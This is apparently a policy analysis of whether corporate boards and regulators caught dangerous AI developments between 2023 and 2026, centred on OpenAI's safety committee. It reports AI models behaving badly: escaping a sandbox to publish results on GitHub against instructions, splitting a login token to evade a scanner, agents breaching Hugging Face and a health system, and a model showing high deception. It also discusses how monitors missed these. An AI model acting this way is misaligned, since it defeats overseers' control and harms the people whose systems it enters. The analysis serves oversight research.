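These differences are very large, but each group has so few banks that one or two unusual ones could have produced much of the effect. Aebi and colleagues estimate that a bank with a risk committee did worse than one without unless the committee met about seven times a year, and the average committee met four times.

Both studies have trouble separating cause from effect. A cautious bank may make safer loans and also appoint a powerful risk officer, so the officer may appear to have caused the caution. Or a bank that has just lost money may cut its risks and strengthen its controls at the same time. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for the first explanation, since banks that did badly in the 1998 Russian crisis had weaker risk functions for years afterwards and did not improve them more than other banks did.

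To get around this, they predicted each bank's score from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk functions after 1998, which the bank's own character could hardly have caused. The link with lower risk remained, which makes it more likely that strong risk functions helped reduce risk, though banks of similar size may have other things in common. Aebi and colleagues had no comparable method and acknowledged that hidden differences between banks could affect their results.

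Neither study tested internal audit, and both mainly measured results for banks and their shareholders. They moderately support having a risk officer who can report directly to the board and a committee that meets often. They are weak evidence that either would prevent an AI catastrophe, and the AI industry has no comparable record of losses from such catastrophes.

### OpenAI's committee and its safety teams

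By this standard, OpenAI's committee has strong powers but may have too little help. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence in September 2026 that the nonprofit had any staff to help the committee oversee the company, although it had hired people to make grants and run its operations. The nonprofit had no chief executive either. The restructuring agreements require the company to give the nonprofit the resources and personnel it reasonably needs for its mission. OpenAI may have assigned people to the committee without announcing it, but it could easily publish the number.

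The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, and that its requests for more data had caused other delays. He said there had been no pushback. His testimony is good evidence that directors get useful information when a release is approaching. But the Hugging Face breach began in testing, and OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warning signs.

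In July, OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice-president as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). If one executive is responsible for both research progress and the team that challenges it, that team loses some of its independence.

The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. An OpenAI spokesperson denied this in an update to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), saying, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

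The two accounts differ mostly over whether what remains of Preparedness still counts as a team. Nobody disputes that senior staff within existing teams are now responsible for subjects such as biology and hacking. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness since February, has moved to work on the implications of AI that improves itself.

There is a reasonable case for the change. The Next Web points out that a central risk team can become a place where people file warnings instead of acting on them, while specialists who sit with the engineers may notice problems sooner. But these specialists may also come to share the engineers' deadlines, and it is less clear who would notice if moderate risks in hacking and self-improvement added up to a serious one. Jain could be that person. OpenAI did hold back GPT-6.1 Astra in September, after the reorganisation.

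The team's name matters less to the board than whether Jain can take a disagreement to the SSC without an executive's permission, and whether the committee has anyone to check what Jain's teams report. OpenAI's embedded assessors do some of that checking, since Transluce can raise concerns with the committee directly, but their pilots last only weeks or months. A permanent staff of even five people who could read test results and incident logs themselves would cost OpenAI very little compared with a paused training run.

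## Whether boards and regulators have caught dangerous changes

A board or a regulator has caught a dangerous change only if four things happened in this order:

1. Someone detected the change.
2. Someone told the board or the regulator.
3. The board or the regulator acted.
4. The action came before the harm.

We also need to ask who acted in each case. If engineers notice a jump in Heron's hacking ability and their managers stop the training without telling anyone else, the danger has passed, but no board or regulator caught it. Boards and regulators are needed when managers would rather carry on, and managers who were careful this year may not be next year, with a more tempting model.

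### What OpenAI's directors were not told

The earliest public evidence about a frontier developer's board comes from Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who was a director of OpenAI until November 2023. In May 2024 Toner told *The TED AI Show*, a podcast, that the board had learned from Twitter about ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. She also said that Sam Altman had several times given directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Altman disputes her account.

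ChatGPT was a modest change, because developers could already pay to use similar models. GPT-4 was a much bigger one. Keach Hagey's 2025 biography of Altman, *The Optimist*, describes two incidents from the winter before its release. In one, Altman told directors that a safety board run jointly with Microsoft had approved three additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the safety board had approved only one. In the other, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval. OpenAI's directors found out when an employee told one of them in a hallway after a board meeting.

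In both incidents, the second step failed. Staff knew what had happened, but directors learned of it only because one of them asked for documents and another happened to meet an employee who knew about it.

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but they gave the public no examples. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft. Within five days Altman had agreed to return, and three of the four directors who had voted against him lost their seats.

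OpenAI's board took the strongest action a board can take when it dismissed Sam Altman as CEO in November 2023, but it probably wasn't responding to a dangerous model. Reuters reported at the time that researchers had sent the board a letter warning about a powerful discovery called Q*, while a source told The Verge that the board had never received such a letter. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal came from a loss of trust and not from worries about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary of the firm's findings.

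Toner's complaint and WilmerHale's conclusion can both be right, because directors who don't believe what the chief executive tells them can't oversee safety, even if they aren't worried about a particular model.

The episode is better evidence about the third step. The directors had the legal authority to dismiss Altman, but they couldn't enforce the decision once most of the staff sided with him. An order to hold one model back for a month would probably be easier to enforce, since employees wouldn't have to choose between their leader and the board.

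### The delays that the SSC requested

The SSC's record somewhat supports that guess. In court, Zico Kolter described two formal requests for a delay, and *Not For Private Gain* treats them as evidence that OpenAI is keeping its promise to let the committee halt releases.

These seem to be the only publicly known cases in which directors of a frontier developer held back a model over safety. Kolter was testifying about his own committee's work in a lawsuit over whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission, so he had a reason to make the committee look good. But he was under oath, and his testimony could have been checked against OpenAI's records.

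His testimony leaves out most of what an outsider would need to judge the two delays. He didn't name the models or give the reasons, so the committee may have found a dangerous ability or only been waiting for a missing test. It is also unclear how long the delays lasted or what would have happened without them.

Kolter testified on 12 May, so neither request can have concerned the release of Astra or GPT-6.1 Astra that summer and autumn, or the response to the Hugging Face breach. Nobody has said publicly that the committee stopped anything after he testified.

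Bret Taylor, who chairs both of OpenAI's boards, gave a less encouraging description at the same trial. When lawyers asked whether the nonprofit employed AI safety researchers, he replied that the for-profit company does the research and "ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The question was narrowly about staff, but the SSC belongs to the nonprofit, so one might have expected Taylor to mention that the nonprofit also checks the company's work.

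### The SSC and the Hugging Face breach

Agents that break out of a test clearly fall within the committee's remit. Kolter told the Associated Press in 2025 that its work covered "the entire swath of safety and security issues", according to Fortune. But OpenAI has not said whether anyone told the committee about the warning signs or the decision to restart the tests on 7 July. Not For Private Gain also quotes an OpenAI employee who said that "related incidents have been happening for a while", so there may have been earlier occasions to inform the committee.

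The committee's part in the later review is also unclear. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that the repairs were subject to review under its "established safety governance processes", and named the SSC and the Safety Advisory Group. The passage describes each body's general role but mentions no change that either demanded. By 11 September, Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents, and OpenAI had not answered TechCrunch's question about his views.

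The committee probably could not have stopped the attack once it was under way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. An engineer could easily end a test in that time, but part-time directors might need most of a day to arrange a call.

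A board can still affect what happens in that day by setting rules beforehand. Under OpenAI's new procedure, staff who receive the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI says the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. Managers with a deadline might be tempted to cut back on the monitoring, and a committee could forbid them to.

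Directors could also review decisions to restart. OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations two days after it discovered the takeover of an internal service, though nothing obliged it to restart so soon. If the company had needed the committee's agreement, a director might have asked what the agents had been doing on that service, and the answer would have included the message board. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart, but the plan in its technical report gives these jobs to company staff and does not mention telling the SSC.

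### The pauses and withheld models of 2026

Developers held back models or training at least four times in 2026. In all four cases, the company knew about the problem. It is much harder to establish whether the decision came from a board, a safety framework or management.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Staff were using it on a limited, monitored basis. In one test they told it to post its results only on Slack. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and then published the results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. In another case a scanner blocked it from using a login token, so it split the token into pieces that the scanner wouldn't recognise.

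OpenAI paused internal use, built new tests from these failures and added a monitor that tracks a whole session instead of one action at a time. It then replayed some of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. The company disclosed all this on 20 July, several weeks after restoring limited access.

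The pause came before any serious harm but after the model had reached the outside world. OpenAI quickly withdrew the GitHub post, but other participants in the same public contest had already built on it.

Within the same few months, one OpenAI model escaped its sandbox and the company paused it, while agents running another model escaped theirs and the company let the tests continue. The SSC oversaw both. One clear difference is that OpenAI was closely monitoring staff use of the first model, whereas the monitors that read models' reasoning did not run on the hacking evaluations in the second case. So what a company monitors may affect the outcome more than its board's powers do.

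OpenAI slowed its work in August partly because Astra might have Critical hacking ability. In a later account of the model's path to release, OpenAI said that criminals might use Astra, or that Astra might cause harm on its own by taking actions nobody had authorised. The second danger also exists during development, which explains why OpenAI slowed training as well as the release.

OpenAI's framework set the threshold that triggered the pause, but it didn't specify the safeguards for a Critical model, so someone had to decide what to pause and when to resume. Under the framework, that was the job of the company's leaders, overseen by the SSC. The August announcement mentions the threshold but not the SSC.

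OpenAI did slow down, but only briefly. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August, ten days after publicly saying the run was on hold. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that by 3 September the company was releasing GPT-6 Astra, with access to its strongest hacking abilities limited to a small group of trusted testers. TechCrunch described the SSC as having the final say on such releases. If that is right, the committee presumably agreed to this one and may have insisted on the limits.

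The US government also knew about the delay, but only because OpenAI chose to tell officials after it had made the decision. A White House official told Axios that the company had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plans.

Anthropic responded that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The false police tip, which Anthropic disclosed in October, makes that claim look less justified.

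OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

The Preparedness Framework probably didn't require this decision. Its Critical levels concern biological and chemical research, hacking and AI research, and a model can be deceptive without crossing any of them. The decision therefore looks like a judgement by Jain's team or by senior managers. The SSC could have made or approved it, but OpenAI has not said whether it did.

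This is the most impressive of the four cases because the company gave up a launch that was only weeks away, without pressure from a public scandal about that model. But it was under heavy scrutiny over Hugging Face at the time, so it is hard to tell how much of its caution would last once that scrutiny eased.

Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before limiting its release to selected partners. The restriction reduced the danger of misuse by customers, but it could not have prevented an accident inside the company during those six weeks.

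Anthropic used to promise that it would pause training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's ability to control them. Axios reports that it rolled back that promise in February, the month staff began using Mythos Preview, which makes it less likely that a framework forced a halt at the company. It is not publicly known whether Anthropic's board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust reviewed the decision to restrict the model.

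In its statements about the long-running model and the August slowdown, OpenAI attributes the decisions to "we". That wording is consistent with managers making the decisions, but a company might also use it if its board had insisted on them. Outsiders can conclude only that management was willing to carry the decisions out.

### What regulators have found

As of early December 2026, no public case seems to exist in which a report required by an AI law led an authority to find or stop a danger it would not otherwise have known about. In the closest cases, officials learned of the problem late or from someone else. Hugging Face raised the alarm about the July breach, and outside researchers discovered the hijacked German wiki.

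In September 2026 news emerged that OpenAI's agents had also hacked into Australia's national health system. The Australian government says OpenAI did not report the hack for 84 days, according to *OpenAI Defends Safety Record Amid Hack Fallout as Trump Touts AI Self-Regulation* (2026).

Eighty-four days is more than five times as long as California allows for reporting a critical safety incident. The two periods may not be comparable, since California's deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident and the Australian period may start earlier. But a health service needs to know quickly that someone has accessed its systems, whoever is at fault.

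Legislators and campaigners also acted on public information. Ogles (2026), who chairs the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, wrote to Altman on 31 July, ten days after OpenAI's announcement. MacKenzie's *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident* reports that a coalition of AI policy and safety leaders asked the administration for an independent investigation. The Commission's requests for information and the states' investigations also came after disclosure. None of these actions caught the incident, though such inquiries may prevent the next one.

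In June, before GPT-5.6 came out, the federal government asked OpenAI to stagger the model's release. It restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models the same month. No mandatory federal reporting system existed, so officials must have relied on voluntary disclosure, their own tests or public information. No one has shown that the restrictions prevented an attack.

The clearest success by a government body came from testing. In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws that OpenAI did not know about in ChatGPT Agent, a product that could operate a computer for its user. According to OpenAI, an attacker could have taken control of the agent's session by combining the flaws with a trick on the AI itself, and this worked about half the time. The company fixed the flaws within one business day. They were faults in a product rather than a dangerous new ability, and CAISI was able to look for them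 because OpenAI had agreed to give it access.

The United States has since moved further towards voluntary promises. In September President Trump and technology executives agreed on a framework for companies to "self-regulate", with controls, audits and board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, and Elon Musk compared it to "grading each other's homework". If the federal government relies on boards this way, it matters that so little is known about what they have done.

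### How the cases score

In the table, "overseer" means a board or a public authority. "Unknown" means that nobody has disclosed the answer.

| Case | Who detected it? | Was an overseer told? | Did an overseer act? | Before harm? | Who acted first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4 test in India (2022)** | Staff | Board, by chance | Not at the time | No known harm | Nobody |
| **Altman's dismissal (2023)** | Directors | Only in part | Yes, but reversed within days | No specific danger known | Board |
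| **ChatGPT Agent flaws (2025)** | CAISI | CAISI found them itself | Yes, by alerting OpenAI | Yes, as far as is known | CAISI |
| **SSC's two delay requests (by May 2026)** | Unknown | Yes | Yes | Probably | Board committee |
| **Long-running model (2026)** | OpenAI | Unknown | Unknown | Before serious harm | OpenAI, probably management |
| **Hugging Face breach (2026)** | Staff, who missed its importance | Authorities, afterwards; board unknown | Afterwards | No | Hugging Face |
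| **Astra slowdown (2026)** | OpenAI | White House, voluntarily; board unknown | Unknown | Yes, as far as is known | OpenAI, probably management |
| **GPT-6.1 Astra (2026)** | OpenAI | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, as far as is known | OpenAI, probably management |
| **Mythos Preview (2026)** | Anthropic | Board unknown | Board unknown; US government later | Yes, as far as is known | Anthropic, probably management |
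| **German wiki (2026)** | Outside researchers | Commission, afterwards | Unknown | No, but no measurable harm | Outside researchers |
| **Australian health system (2026)** | Unknown | Government, late | Unknown | No | Unknown |
| **False police tip (2026)** | Anthropic, after two months | Police, afterwards | Objected afterwards | No, but little harm | Anthropic |

An overseer acted in time in at most two of the twelve cases, the SSC's delays and CAISI's discovery. Neither involved a report that an AI law required. Management probably acted first in four cases, and in each it decided to hold back a model or its training.

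A success rate calculated from this table would be misleading because the table mixes very different events, from a launch that a company called off to a message in a spam folder. One more disclosure from OpenAI could also change several rows, since the company has never said what the SSC did in the summer of 2026.

### Why the silence is hard to interpret

Some kinds of case are more likely to become public than others. An attack on another company tends to become news because the victim has a reason to speak. A company may announce a pause because pausing makes it look responsible. But when directors send managers back for more tests, neither side has much reason to tell anyone. The SSC's two delays became public only because Musk had sued.

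Reports to regulators are even harder to see. Californians can't obtain them through records requests. OpenAI's leaders must also meet regularly with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, but according to Not For Private Gain, there is no public information about how often they meet or what they discuss. An official might have read a quarterly summary and persuaded a company to fix a serious weakness without anyone outside hearing of it.

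A rough calculation shows how much this secrecy matters. Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that California's reporting system works, and that a working system would have produced three successes by now. The chance that a working system would still show no public success depends on how often successes become known:

- **If each has an 80% chance of becoming public:** 0.2³ = 0.8%. Hearing of no successes should lower confidence in the system from 50% to about 1%.
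- **If each has a 20% chance:** 0.8³ = 51%. Confidence should fall only to about 34%.

Three successes is also a generous assumption because the laws are so new. SB 53's duties began eleven months ago, so a company that reports every quarter has filed only a few summaries. The Commission has had its enforcement powers for four months, and the laws in New York and Illinois have not yet taken effect. If a working system would have produced only one success so far, and that success had a 20% chance of becoming public, confidence that the system works should fall to about 44%.

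Regulators are also still learning the job. One of Ziosi's co-authors on *Trust but Verify* has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services. It would be unfair to judge that office by what it found before it had staff who could interpret the reports it received.

Confidentiality may hide successes, but the Hugging Face case is a known failure. Its public dates show that no authority received the warning in time.

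### The case for and against oversight

Kolter's testimony supports the case for oversight. A committee of directors asked for delays and apparently got them without resistance, which is more than most corporate boards could show. The committee may also have had more influence than the two delays suggest, because the threat of a refusal can change what managers propose. If Jain knew that the SSC would reject a deceptive model, managers had a reason to withdraw GPT-6.1 Astra before the committee voted.

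The same could be true of regulators. A company that must describe its risks to the AI Office every six months may look for weaknesses it would otherwise ignore. OpenAI might have published much less about Hugging Face if it had not expected questions from attorneys general and EU regulators.

Even if all of this is true, the theory is hard to disprove, because it counts as a success for oversight whether a committee stops a model or managers stop it first. The managers' restraint also has simpler explanations. OpenAI had just suffered an embarrassing breach and was planning to sell shares to the public, so a second disaster could have hurt it far more than a delayed launch. Anthropic, which has no committee with the SSC's powers, also restricted a model.

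The Hugging Face breach is the sceptics' best evidence. OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*), and no board or regulator is known to have asked a useful question in the preceding two months. Hugging Face raised the alarm itself, even though OpenAI had a published framework and a committee with unusually strong powers, and was required to report risks from internal use to California.

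The two sides are partly describing different stages of a model's life cycle. The delays Kolter described arose around the committee's reviews of models, when managers had to bring it evidence and wanted an answer. The warnings before the breach arose during training and testing, when nobody was due to report to a director or an official. This evidence suggests that oversight works better when the company needs someone's agreement to proceed than when overseers depend on staff to volunteer bad news.

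That pattern rests on one person's testimony and one well-documented failure, so it could easily be wrong. OpenAI could test it by publishing the dates of the SSC's delays, the reasons for them, and what the committee knew before 11 July. Few details about models that have since gone on sale should still be secret. So far, outsiders can verify very little of the committee's behavior or results, although Christiano, who now sits on it, wrote when he joined that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".
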